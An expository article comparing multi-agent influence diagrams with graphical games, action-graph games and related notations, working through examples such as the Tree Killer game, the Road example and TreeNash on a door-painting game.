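# Multi-agent influence diagrams compared with graphical games, action-graph games, game networks and networks of influence diagrams

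## What makes one description of a game more compact than another?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more decision-makers make choices and each one's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Auctions, traffic and card games are examples. The two standard ways to write down a game for mathematical analysis, a table and a tree, grow very quickly as the game gets larger. A table for sixty players with two options each would be too large for any computer's memory. Since 2000, researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several graph-based notations that describe many large games with far fewer numbers, including multi-agent influence diagrams, graphical games, action-graph games, game networks and networks of influence diagrams. These notations exploit different regularities, so one may make a game's description enormously shorter while another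 hardly shortens it.

### The table

A tram passenger either buys a ticket for 2 or rides without one. The tram company either sends an inspector, which costs it 1, or doesn't. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine of 10. The passenger and the company are the *players*, their options are *actions*, and the numbers in the table are *payoffs*, with the passenger's listed first.

| | Company inspects | Company does not inspect |
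|---|---|---|
| Passenger buys a ticket | −2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Passenger rides free | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for the game. Here each player moves once, so a *pure* strategy is just an action, and a *mixed* strategy assigns a probability to each action. No pair of pure strategies is stable in this game. If the passenger always buys, the company saves money by not inspecting. If the company never inspects, the passenger stops buying, and inspecting becomes profitable again. The strategies are stable when the passenger buys with probability 0.9 and the company inspects with probability 0.2. Given the other's strategy, the passenger expects −2 from either action and the company expects 1.8, so neither gains by changing alone. Such a set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has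 at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies.

Game theorists call the table the *normal form* (or strategic form). The tram game's table holds eight numbers, two payoffs in each of four cells. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ combinations of actions, and each combination has a payoff for every player, so the table holds $n \cdot m^n$ numbers. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013) starts from the two-action case, where the game consists of $n$ matrices with $2^n$ entries each. With two actions each, twenty players need 20 × 1,048,576 = 20,971,520 numbers, and adding a twenty-first player brings the total to 44,040,192.

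That count is the game's *representation size* in the normal form. A game's representation size in a given notation is the number of payoffs and probabilities needed to specify it. The normal form's size often overstates how much information the game contains. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) describes agents along a road, each with three actions, where an agent's payoff depends on the actions of at most four agents including itself. A matrix of $3^4 = 81$ entries is therefore enough to specify one agent's payoffs. With $L$ agents on each side of the road, the normal form uses $3^{2L}$ entries for the same agent. For ten agents a side, that is about 3.5 billion entries, in which each of the 81 payoffs appears about 43 million times.

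### The tree

The *extensive form* shows the order of moves and who knows what, both of which a table leaves out. It is a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action or a chance outcome, and each leaf gives a payoff for every player. *Information sets* group the points that a player cannot tell apart, and the player must behave the same way at every point in a group.

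*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses a hiring game as its example. Chance makes a worker hard-working or lazy. The worker knows his temperament and decides whether to go to university. An algorithm acting for a company then observes whether he went, but not his temperament, and hires or rejects him. The algorithm's decision appears at four points in the game tree, one for each combination of temperament and education. These points form two information sets, one for workers who went to university and one for those who didn't.

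Three two-way splits give eight leaves and sixteen payoffs. The company's payoff depends only on whether the worker is hard-working and whether it hires him, so its eight payoffs take at most four distinct values. The tree still lists all eight, and a reader can find the pattern only by comparing leaves. La Mura (2013) argues in *Game Networks* that game trees in general don't get smaller when different leaves have identical payoffs or the same actions recur at different information sets. He adds that changing a few details of the situation usually means rewriting the whole tree. For another game with eight leaves, in which a bully sees what a man orders in a pub and then decides whether to fight him, La Mura counts 16 payoff numbers in the tree and 8 in his own notation.

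If every path through a game tree contains the same sequence of decisions, the number of leaves is exponential in the number of decisions, as Koller and Milch (2001) point out in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Turning the tree into a table tends to make the description even larger, because the table lists every pure strategy, and each pure strategy specifies an action at every information set. In the hiring game, each side has two information sets with two options at each, so it has four pure strategies. The table therefore has 4 × 4 cells and 32 payoffs, while the tree had 16. A player with twenty such information sets has over a million pure strategies.

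A game tree can be more compact than a diagram. When some choices end the game immediately, the tree stops at those points, and Koller and Milch acknowledge that a naive diagram of such an asymmetric game can be exponentially larger than its tree. But when all players move once and simultaneously, the tree has exactly as many payoffs as the table, so it is no more compact.

### Small tables joined by a graph

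The idea behind most of the newer notations comes from probability theory, which has the same difficulty. A joint distribution over 20 two-valued variables has $2^{20}$ entries, one for each combination. A *Bayesian network* replaces this one large table with a small table for each variable. Its graph has a node for every variable and arrows with no cycles, and a variable's table gives its probabilities for each setting of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it. The joint distribution is the product of the small tables:

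$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathrm{parents}(X_i))$$

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014) illustrates this with two baseball managers. Alice, whose team is batting, may order a runner to steal a base. Bob, whose team is pitching, may call a pitch-out, a defensive pitch that makes a steal riskier. Both know who is leading. Suppose they follow fixed habits. When Alice leads, she orders a steal with probability 0.75 and Bob calls a pitch-out with probability 0.9. A stealing runner is out with probability 0.8 against a pitch-out and 0.6 without one. The network has arrows from the leader to both managers' choices, and from both choices to whether the runner is out. Given that Alice leads, the probability of a steal, a pitch-out and an out together is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.54.

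If one team or the other is always in the lead, each of the four variables has two values. A full joint table then needs 15 independent numbers, and the network needs 9. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of variables. For a chain of twenty two-valued variables, each depending only on the one before, the network needs 39 numbers and the full table needs 1,048,575.

Missing arrows make a description more compact. No arrow runs from the leader to the runner's fate, so the score affects the runner only through what the managers do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for *d-separation*, a test that extends this reading to any pair of variables. Information passes along a path of arrows unless something blocks it. Knowing a variable blocks the path if the arrows run straight through that variable or both point out of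 it. If both arrows point into a variable, the path is blocked unless that variable or one of its descendants is known. So Alice's and Bob's choices are independent once the leader is known. If we also learn that the runner was not out, they become dependent: when Alice leads, the chance that she ordered a steal is about 0.38 if Bob called a pitch-out and about 0.55 if he didn't, because a stealing runner is less likely to survive a pitch-out. Two variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph if all paths between them are blocked, and dependent in at least one such distribution if any path is open.

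*Influence diagrams*, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson described in 1984, extend Bayesian networks from describing what people do to representing what a single decision-maker *should* do. They add decision nodes, which have no probability table because the agent chooses one, and utility nodes, which turn the values of their parents into a payoff. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. Once the agent picks a rule for each decision, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network, and we can compute the expected payoff.

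In the baseball example, suppose Alice can now choose her strategy while Bob keeps his habit. With Gal and Pfeffer's payoffs, when Alice leads and Bob calls a pitch-out, a steal brings her −60 if the runner is out and 110 if he is safe, an average of −26. Without the pitch-out, the average is −4. Bob calls pitch-outs nine times in ten, so stealing is worth −23.8 to her and holding the runner is worth 9, which shows that her old habit was a poor one. This becomes a game when Bob can also reconsider his habit, a situation that multi-agent influence diagrams can represent.

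### Treewidth

How quickly a computer can work with a network depends on the shape of the graph as well as the size of its tables. The usual measure of shape is *treewidth*, or how far a graph is from being a tree.

One definition goes by taking the graph apart. Remove the vertices one at a time, and after each removal connect all the remaining neighbours of that vertex to one another. Write down how many neighbours each vertex had at the moment it went. The largest of these counts is the width of that order of removal, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves. (For a Bayesian network, first link any parents that share a child and then ignore the direction of the arrows.)

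A path has treewidth 1 because, if its vertices are eliminated in order from one end, each has at most one remaining neighbour when it is eliminated. A complete graph on $n$ vertices has treewidth $n-1$ because whichever vertex is eliminated first has $n-1$ neighbours.

Each removal corresponds to summing a variable out of a joint distribution, which a program does by building a table over that variable and its current neighbours. With two-valued variables and treewidth $w$, the largest table in the best order has $2^{w+1}$ entries. That is 4 entries for a path of twenty variables and 1,048,576 for a complete graph of twenty. The number of neighbours alone predicts table size poorly. In a square grid of 30 by 30 vertices, no vertex has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth is 30 and the largest table has about two billion entries.

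### Fewer numbers, faster computation, visible structure

The word "compact" can be misleading, as the grid shows. A formalism can require fewer numbers, allow faster computation, or make structure visible in the graph, and it may do one of these without the others.

A game with a compact description can still be slow to solve. In the graphical games of Kearns and colleagues, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. This saves exponential space if each player has few neighbours, but Kearns and colleagues remark that the restriction seems insufficient to make Nash equilibria tractable, just as it is insufficient for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks. Their efficient algorithm, which finds approximate equilibria, requires a graph that is a tree or becomes one when a few vertices are merged. Blum and colleagues have a method for more general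 graphs, but Bhat and Leyton-Brown (2012) report in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* that its running time is exponential in the treewidth of the underlying graph.

The usual way of stating speed can also mislead, because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. A procedure that reads every entry of a normal form once counts as efficient, though for twenty players it reads twenty million entries. If the same game is described in a few hundred numbers and the procedure still goes through all twenty million payoffs, it counts as exponential because the input is shorter, even though the procedure is no slower.

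A diagram can make a game's structure visible without making its description much smaller. In the influence-diagram version of the hiring game, no arrow runs from the university decision to the company's payoff, so a reader can see that the company doesn't value the degree for itself. Omitting this dependence only reduces the number of payoffs to list from sixteen to twelve.

A given kind of graph also cannot show some regularities. If Alice's runner stays put, he cannot be out stealing, whatever Bob calls. The pitch-out matters only if the runner tries to steal, a pattern known as *context-specific independence*. The Bayesian network still needs an arrow from the pitch-out to the out, because the pitch-out sometimes affects the out, and the redundant rows stay in the table. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer (2012), in *Temporal Action-Graph Games*, give a larger example. Twenty cars arrive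 at a three-lane tollbooth in four waves, and each driver cares only about how many cars have chosen his lane by the time he does. The game is highly regular, but a straightforward multi-agent influence diagram of it contains very little structure. A graph with lanes as its nodes, instead of drivers' decisions, captures the regularity. Some games have no regularity. Bhat and Leyton-Brown show how to write any game in their action-based notation, but an arbitrary game written this way is no smaller than its normal form.

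### A short chronology

La Mura published game networks, which use separate arcs for probability and payoff dependence, in 2000. Koller and Milch published multi-agent influence diagrams in 2001, although Jiang and colleagues describe the two representations as concurrent inventions. Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games, also in 2001. Free online copies of several papers from this period are dated between 2011 and 2014 because they went online long after publication.

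Gal and Pfeffer's 2003 conference paper, *A Language for Modeling Agents' Decision Making Processes in Games*, introduced networks of influence diagrams, whose nodes are whole mental models of a game. A longer journal article followed in 2008. Bhat and Leyton-Brown introduced action-graph games, whose nodes are actions rather than players, in 2004, and Jiang and colleagues added time steps and observations in 2009.

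The later additions build on multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). In causal games (Hammond et al., 2023), the arrows represent causal relationships, so one can ask what would happen if somebody intervened. Incomplete-information MAIDs, from *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025), drop the assumption that all the players agree on which game they are playing.

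## What does a multi-agent influence diagram show about a game?

Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view. She could poison the tree. Bob wouldn't know she had done it, but he would notice the tree getting sick. He could then pay for a tree doctor, whose treatment makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice has to decide about the patio before the weather gets cold. By then she knows whether a doctor came, but she can't see how healthy the tree is.

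Koller and Milch call this the Tree Killer example and use it to introduce multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs). The game has three decisions (Poison, Doctor and Patio) and two chance events (whether the tree gets sick and whether it dies). The MAID shows who makes each decision, what they know when they make it, and which outcomes each player cares about. A reader can also work out from the diagram, without any numbers, that the game can be solved in the order Doctor, Patio, Poison, even though Alice decides about the poison first.

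### The definition

A MAID consists of a set of agents and a directed graph without cycles. The graph has three types of node.

| Node | Drawn as | What determines its value | In the Tree Killer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Oval | A probability table, given the node's parents | Sick, Dead |
| Decision | Rectangle | The agent who owns the node | Poison and Patio (Alice), Doctor (Bob) |
| Utility | Diamond | A payoff table, given the node's parents | Alice's view and her cost of poisoning; Bob's tree and his doctor's bill |

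Each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent, and utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows that the node's value depends on the parent, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information edge* and usually drawn as a dotted line, shows something the agent observes before choosing. The choice can depend only on those observations.

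The Tree Killer diagram has three information edges. Sick → Doctor means that Bob sees the tree's condition before deciding whether to call a doctor. Poison → Patio and Doctor → Patio mean that Alice remembers whether she poisoned the tree and sees whether a doctor came before she decides about the patio. Sick has no edge to Patio because Alice can't observe the tree's health. The other edges show what the remaining variables depend on. Sick depends on Poison, and Dead depends on Sick and Doctor. Alice's view depends on Dead and Patio, and the cost of poisoning depends on Poison. The value of Bob's tree depends on Dead, and his bill depends on Doctor.

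Koller and Milch use "MAID" for the graph together with its probabilities and payoffs. Hammond and colleagues use it for the graph alone, and call the graph with these numbers a multi-agent influence *model*. The distinction is useful because some facts about a game follow from the graph whatever the numbers are.

A *decision rule* gives a probability distribution over the agent's actions for each combination of values of the decision's parents. Bob's rule has two rows, one for a sick tree and one for a healthy one. Alice's rule for the patio has four. A strategy is a rule for each of an agent's decisions, and a strategy profile $\sigma$ is one strategy for each agent.

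A decision rule has exactly the same form as the probability table of a chance node, so fixing the rule at a decision turns it into a chance node. Fixing all of them gives a Bayesian network, as with a single-agent influence diagram, and so a joint distribution $P_\sigma$. Agent $a$'s expected utility is then

$$EU_a(\sigma) = \sum_{U \in \mathcal{U}_a} \; \sum_{\mathbf{pa} \in \mathrm{dom}(\mathrm{Pa}(U))} U(\mathbf{pa}) \, P_\sigma(\mathbf{pa})$$

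where $\mathcal{U}_a$ is the set of utility nodes that belong to $a$, and $\mathbf{pa}$ runs over the possible values of the parents of $U$. The outer sum means that an agent's payoff is a total of local terms, each of which depends on only a few variables. Alice's payoff is a four-row table for the view plus a two-row table for the poison, although the game has 32 combinations of decisions and chance events. Nash equilibrium has its usual meaning, with $EU_a$ as each agent's payoff.

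### Strategic relevance

An agent may need to know how another agent will choose in order to choose well. The Tree Killer game is an example, using illustrative numbers. The tree gets sick with probability 0.8 if Alice poisons it and 0.1 if she doesn't. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9, or 0.3 if a doctor treats it, and a healthy tree always survives. The patio is worth 60 to Alice with the view and −20 without it, and the poison costs her 2. A living tree is worth 100 to Bob, and the doctor charges 20.

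Alice's best choice can depend on Bob's rule for calling a doctor, even when she sees the same thing. Suppose she has poisoned the tree and a doctor has come. If Bob calls a doctor only for a sick tree, Alice can infer that the tree is sick and will die with probability 0.3. Building is then worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 4, so she should build. If Bob instead calls a doctor every autumn as a precaution, she learns nothing from the visit. The tree is sick with probability 0.8 and will die with probability 0.24, so building is worth −0.8 and she should not build.

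Bob doesn't have this problem, because how likely Alice was to poison his tree makes no difference to his choice. If the tree is sick, calling the doctor leaves him with 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 on average, and not calling leaves him with 10.

Koller and Milch say that a decision $D$ *strategically relies* on a decision $D'$ (or that $D'$ is *strategically relevant* to $D$) if some rule for $D$ is optimal given one strategy profile but not given a second profile that differs only in the rule at $D'$. Hammond and colleagues use a stricter version, which excludes cases where the rule for $D$ needs changing only in situations that never arise under the second profile.

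Checking this definition directly would mean comparing optimal rules across infinitely many profiles. Koller and Milch replace it with a test on the graph, *s-reachability*. To find out whether $D$ relies on $D'$:

1. Find the utility nodes that belong to the agent who makes decision $D$ and that can be reached from $D$ by following the arrows. The agent can't affect its other utility nodes by its choice at $D$, so they don't matter.
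2. Add a dummy parent to $D'$, with a single arrow into $D'$. Its value stands for the rule in use at $D'$.
3. Treat $D$ and all its parents as known.
4. Look for an open path from the dummy to any of the utility nodes from step 1, using the rules of d-separation. If there is one, $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$.

The dummy parent of Doctor has a path through Doctor and Dead to Alice's view. Alice knows neither value when she decides about the poison, so the path is open and Poison relies on Doctor. The dummy parent of Patio has a shorter open path to her view, so Poison relies on Patio too.

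A path leads from Poison's dummy parent through Poison, Sick and Dead to the value of Bob's tree, but Bob observes Sick, which blocks it. The only other route goes through Patio, and it is blocked at nodes where two arrows meet and which Bob doesn't observe. Every path from Patio's dummy parent is blocked in the same way, either at Patio or at Alice's view. So Bob's decision, Doctor, relies on neither of Alice's decisions.

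Patio relies on Doctor even though Alice observes Bob's action, because she needs his rule to interpret that action as evidence about the tree. In the graph, arrows from Doctor's dummy parent and from Sick meet at Doctor, and knowing the value at a meeting point opens the path. The path then continues from Sick through Dead to the view. Patio doesn't rely on Poison, because Alice knows whether she poisoned the tree, and that known value blocks the path from Poison's dummy parent.

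The same thing happens in a small card game from the same paper. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the second player sees the bet but not the card. The second player's decision relies on the first player's, because a bet from someone who often bluffs is weaker evidence of a good card. In the hiring game from Hammond and colleagues, each decision relies on the other. What a degree indicates about a worker depends on which workers go to university, and whether a worker should go depends on how the algorithm treats degrees.

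Simultaneous moves don't always make players rely on each other. Koller and Milch give a diagram in which neither agent sees the other's move, but one agent's payoff doesn't depend on the other's choice, so that agent can choose without considering what the other will do.

If the test finds no open path, $D$ doesn't rely on $D'$, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If it finds one, some probabilities and payoffs for the same graph would make $D$ rely on $D'$, but the actual ones may not. For example, if a patio were worth 10 to Alice with or without the view, she would always build, but the path from Doctor's dummy parent would still be there. A test that uses only the graph can't do better. The test takes time linear in the number of nodes for each decision, and so at most quadratic time for the whole diagram.

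Later papers have kept the idea. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) makes the dummy parents a permanent part of the diagram, with one "mechanism" node for each variable, and uses arrows between these nodes to show which relies on which. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies Koller and Milch's definition to a simpler class of causal decision models.

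### Solving the game one component at a time

The *relevance graph* has a node for each decision and an arrow from $D$ to $D'$ whenever $D$ relies on $D'$. (Papers disagree about the direction of the arrows. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, use the opposite direction and explain that the 2003 journal version of the original paper had reversed it.) In the Tree Killer example the arrows run from Poison to Doctor, from Poison to Patio and from Patio to Doctor. There is no cycle, so we can start with the decision that relies on nothing and work backwards:

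- **Doctor.** Calling is worth 50 to Bob if the tree is sick, against 10 for not calling. If the tree is healthy, calling is worth 80 and not calling 100. So Bob calls a doctor only for a sick tree.
- **Patio.** Given Bob's rule, a visit means that the tree is sick, and building is worth 4. No visit means that the tree is healthy, and building is worth −20. So Alice builds only if a doctor has come.
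- **Poison.** Given both rules, poisoning is worth 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2 to Alice and not poisoning is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. So she poisons the tree.

Each step is a problem with a single decision. The normal form of the same game has 32 pure strategies for Alice (two options for the poison and 16 possible rules for the patio) and four for Bob, which makes 128 cells and 256 payoffs.

The hiring game has a cycle, so no decision can be solved first. Koller and Milch deal with cycles by grouping decisions into *strongly connected components*. Two decisions are in the same component if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other decisions. A decision that isn't on any cycle is a component by itself. The components can't form a cycle, because all the decisions in them would then belong to a single component.

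The algorithm starts by giving every decision an arbitrary rule that assigns each action positive probability. It takes a component that relies on no other component, treats all decisions outside it as chance nodes, and finds an equilibrium for the decisions inside. Then it keeps the equilibrium rules and moves on to a component that relies only on those already solved. The arbitrary rules elsewhere don't affect the solution, because nothing in the current component relies on them. For a component with several decisions, the algorithm builds a game tree for just that component and gives it to a standard solver.

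The algorithm ensures that no agent can gain by changing its rules within a single component, but an agent might still gain by changing rules in several components at once. Koller and Milch prove that this can't happen if all agents have *perfect recall*, meaning that the parents of each decision include the agent's earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. An agent's later decisions then never rely on its earlier ones.

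Milch and Koller later weakened this condition, requiring only that the relevance graph have no cycles when restricted to any one agent's decisions. They illustrate what happens when this weaker condition fails with a forgetful movie star who is trying to avoid a robot fan. He picks a restaurant tonight and again next week, and he gets a small reward for picking the same one twice, but by next week he will have forgotten where he went. He could base both choices on a fact that only he knows, which would make him consistent without making him predictable to the robot. Basing just one choice on that fact gains him nothing, so checking one decision at a time misses the improvement.

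Hammond and colleagues build a theory of subgames on the same structure. They extend the dummy-parent test to chance and utility nodes. A set of nodes can be solved as a separate game if it contains everything relevant to its own decisions and every node on a directed path between its members. A MAID can have more of these subgames than the equivalent game tree. Requiring an equilibrium in every subgame rules out threats that nobody would carry out. In their example of two taxis choosing in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, this leaves one of three pure equilibria. They also define a "trembling hand" refinement, which requires strategies to remain best responses when others make small mistakes. Finally, they prove that Nash equilibria carry over when a tree is converted into a MAID or the reverse.

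### The Road example

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on a game in which a road is being built from north to south and $n$ people own the plots on either side of it. When the road reaches a plot, its owner chooses one of three types of building to put up. He knows his land's suitability, which has three possible values, and sees what stands on the two plots immediately to the north. His payoff depends on his building, his land, and the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road.

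The MAID has one chance node and one decision for each plot, and no decision has more than three parents, so the size of the diagram grows linearly with $n$. A game tree has to split on all $2n$ variables and has $3^{2n}$ leaves. With four owners that is only 6,561, but the normal form is already hopeless. An owner who observes three variables with three values each has 27 information sets and therefore $3^{27}$ pure strategies, about 7.6 trillion. Each of the two northernmost owners sees only his own land and has 27. Multiplying these gives $3^{60}$, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸ combinations. (Koller and Milch print 4.7 × 10²⁷, which is $3^{58}$ and doesn't match their own formula.)

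In the relevance graph, each owner's decision relies on the decision across the road and on the one directly to the south. It doesn't rely on the decision to the north, because the owner can see that building and its builder's private information doesn't affect him in any other way. The components are therefore the pairs of plots facing each other, and the algorithm solves these pairs one at a time, starting at the southern end.

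For each pair, the algorithm needs a tree with at most 729 leaves, because the tree splits on at most six variables: the two buildings to the north, the suitability of the two plots, and the two decisions. With 34 owners there are 17 of these trees, whereas a single tree for the whole game would have $3^{68}$ leaves, about 2.8 × 10³². Koller and Milch solved the 34-owner game in about 1 hour and 21 minutes, using the general-purpose solver Gambit for the small trees. They reported that the running time grew polynomially with the number of owners, and later described the growth as linear.

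This was one game, and it suits the method very well. However long the road is, no component has more than two decisions.

### When decomposition saves nothing

A small change to the Road example removes the whole advantage. Suppose the same bedrock lies under all the plots and affects how suitable each one is. A building to the north is now evidence about the bedrock, and so about the land across the road, which helps an owner predict what his neighbour opposite will build. He needs to know the northern owner's decision rule to interpret that evidence. Each row now relies on the rows to its north and south, so all 34 decisions fall into one component. The algorithm then has to build the full game tree, although the diagram has gained only one node and an arrow to each plot.

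*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* includes a game in which three landowners each make a plan, get a noisy report of their left neighbour's plan (if there is one), and then build. An owner loses payoff if he departs from his plan. He gains if his building differs from the one on his left, and also if the neighbour on his right copies him. Each owner has to predict what his neighbours will do without seeing their plans exactly, so the six decisions form a single component, even though each payoff term depends on only two of them.

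Crowley (2004) concludes in *Putting MAIDs in Context* that when every decision depends directly or indirectly on every other, a MAID may still be much more compact than a game tree, but it gives no advantage in the time needed to find an equilibrium. Koller and Milch listed using the structure inside a component as their most pressing open algorithmic problem. The continuation method of Blum, Shelton and Koller was one answer.

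### Observations that an agent can ignore

An agent may have no use for something it observes. This matters for computation because the number of rows in a decision rule grows exponentially with the number of the decision's parents. Milch and Koller also give a graphical test for such observations. An observation is ignorable at a decision if no open path leads from it to the agent's downstream utility nodes, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The agent then always has an optimal rule that doesn't use it.

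In a longer-sighted version of the Road example, each owner sees every building to the north. An owner in the seventeenth row observes 32 buildings and his own land, which gives $3^{33}$ information sets, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁵. The test for ignorable observations finds none, although most of this information seems useless. The owner on the west side can't ignore a distant building if the owner on the east side might be reacting to it, and vice versa.

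Milch and Koller delete all the information edges, then put back only those that would be useful to an agent in the reduced diagram, repeating this until no more edges need to be restored. Each owner ends up observing only the two buildings immediately to the north and his own land, so there are 27 information sets again. If the sufficient-recall condition holds, every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original.

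The original game may have other equilibria that the reduced game lacks, and these can be better for everyone. In one of Milch and Koller's examples, a robot knows which of two restaurants has better food but only cares about eating at the same place as a movie star. The star only cares about the food, and he sees where the robot goes before he chooses. Both do best if the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows. But the test treats the robot's knowledge of the food as ignorable, since a robot that is sure of being followed does equally well by choosing at random. Once the edge representing that knowledge is removed, the star can learn nothing about the food from the robot's choice, so the good equilibrium is no longer possible.

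### What stays inside the tables

An arrow into a utility node shows that a payoff depends on a variable, but the graph doesn't show how. The Tree Killer diagram would look the same if Bob hated his tree and hoped it would die. A reader also can't tell from the graph whether two agents want to meet or avoid each other, because that depends on the numbers in the payoff tables.

The graph also does not show context-specific independence, in which a variable stops mattering after certain actions. Crowley's example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to end the game or to pass. With six decisions, the game tree has seven leaves. In a straightforward MAID, the payoff for the sixth decision has all six decisions as parents, so its table needs 64 rows. The payoff is zero in 62 of those rows because a player has already ended the game. The arrow from the fifth decision to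 this payoff looks like any other, although the fifth decision affects the payoff only if the first four were all passes.

S-reachability uses only the arrows, so it can't detect such patterns either, and it may put decisions into one component when the actual payoffs would let us solve them separately. Crowley proposes replacing the large tables with small decision trees that stop as soon as the payoff is settled, which reduces the 64 entries for the last payoff to 21. When a payoff depends only on how many agents took some action, we can also add chance nodes that count those agents.

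## What is gained when each player's payoff depends on only a few others?

The nodes of a multi-agent influence diagram are decisions, chance events and payoffs. In a *graphical game* the nodes are the players, and an edge joins two players if one's action can affect the other's payoff. Kearns and colleagues designed the notation for games in which all players move once, at the same time, and only a few others directly affect each player. Their examples include salespeople who compete with colleagues in neighbouring regions, and employees who deal mainly with their manager and direct reports.

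### The definition

A graphical game consists of an undirected graph with one node per player, and one payoff table per player, called a *local game matrix*. Player $i$'s matrix $M_i$ gives $i$'s payoff for every combination of actions by $i$ and its neighbours $N(i)$, and nobody else's action matters:

$$u_i(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = M_i(x_i, x_{N(i)})$$

If each player has two actions and at most $d$ neighbours, no matrix has more than $2^{d+1}$ entries, so the game needs at most $n \cdot 2^{d+1}$ numbers. With $m$ actions the limit is $n \cdot m^{d+1}$. (Kearns and colleagues count a player as one of its own neighbours, so the $k$ in their formulas is $d+1$.) For twenty players in a row, each with two actions and affected only by the players on either side, the game needs 152 payoffs, against nearly 21 million in the normal form. Any game fits the definition if we join every pair of players, but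 then each matrix is as large as in the normal form.

The number of payoffs in a graphical game depends largely on the player with the most neighbours. Suppose each player has two actions. If one player has 19 neighbours who have no other connections, the graph is a tree, but that player's matrix alone has 1,048,576 entries. A 30-by-30 grid of players has a treewidth of 30 but needs fewer than 28,800 payoffs in total. Kearns (2007), in *Graphical Games*, says that the notation suits games in which each player is strongly influenced by a few others. Congestion games, in which payoffs depend on how many people use the same road or other resource, are better suited to many weak influences.

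Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo live in a row of three houses, and each paints their front door red or blue without knowing the others' choices. Ada gets 1 if her door matches Ben's. Ben gets 1 for matching Ada and another 2 for matching Cleo. Cleo gets 3 if her door is red and Ben's is blue, 1 if hers is blue and his is red, and nothing if they match. The graph is a path with Ben in the middle. Ada's and Cleo's matrices have four entries each and Ben's has eight, which makes 16 payoffs, compared with 24 in the normal form.

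### Finding an equilibrium on a tree

If we fix the mixed strategy of one player in a tree, the groups of players on its different sides no longer affect each other. *TreeNash*, the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues proposed, uses this fact to find equilibria with two passes over the tree:

1. Choose any player as the root. Every other player then has exactly one neighbour in the direction of the root.
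2. Work from the leaves towards the root. For each player $V$ and its rootward neighbour $W$, make a table with an entry for every pair of mixed strategies $(w, v)$. The entry is 1 if $V$ and everyone behind $V$ can all be playing best responses when $W$ plays $w$ and $V$ plays $v$, and 0 if they can't. For each 1, record the strategies of $V$'s other neighbours that make it possible, which Kearns and colleagues call a *witness*.
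3. At the root, choose a strategy that is a best response to some combination of neighbours' strategies that the incoming tables allow.
4. Work back towards the leaves. At each player, look up a witness for the pair already chosen, and assign those strategies to the neighbours further out.

In the door game, let Cleo be the root, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that Ada, Ben and Cleo choose red. Ada expects $b$ from red and $1-b$ from blue, so she chooses red if $b$ is above 1/2, blue if it is below, and either if it is exactly 1/2. Ben expects $a + 2c$ from red and $(1-a) + 2(1-c)$ from blue. He is indifferent when $2a + 4c = 3$. Combining this with Ada's behaviour gives the table that goes from Ben to Cleo:

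| Ben's probability of red | Ada's strategy (the witness) | Values of $c$ for which Ben is also playing a best response |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | Blue | $c \le 3/4$ |
| $0 < b < 1/2$ | Blue | $c = 3/4$ |
| $b = 1/2$ | Red with probability $(3-4c)/2$ | $1/4 \le c \le 3/4$ |
| $1/2 < b < 1$ | Red | $c = 1/4$ |
| $b = 1$ | Red | $c \ge 1/4$ |

Cleo expects $3(1-b)$ from red and $b$ from blue, so she prefers red if $b$ is below 3/4 and blue if it is above. She can't choose red for certain, because $c = 1$ allows only $b = 1$, and then she would prefer blue. She can't choose blue for certain either, because $c = 0$ allows only $b = 0$, and then she would prefer red. She will mix only if $b = 3/4$, which the table allows only at $c = 1/4$. On the way back, the witness for that pair is Ada choosing red. Ben then expects 1.5 from either colour and Cleo expects 0.75 from either, so this is an equilibrium,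 and the table shows there is no other.

Ada's choice depends on Cleo's preferences even though no edge connects them. If we swap Cleo's payoffs, so that she gets 1 for a red door next to a blue one and 3 for a blue door next to a red one, then in the only equilibrium Ben chooses red with probability 1/4 and Ada chooses blue. When two players in a graphical game have no edge between them, neither one's choice directly affects the other's payoff, but they can still influence each other at equilibrium through the players between them.

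### A grid of mixed strategies

Mixed strategies form a continuum, so a computer can't store these tables entry by entry. Kearns and colleagues' faster version of TreeNash restricts every player to multiples of a small step $\tau$ and looks for an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing alone. For payoffs between −1 and 1, they prove that rounding an exact equilibrium to the grid gives an ε-Nash equilibrium if

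$$\tau \le \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2^{k+2}\,k\log k},\ \frac{2}{k\log^2(k/2)}\right)$$

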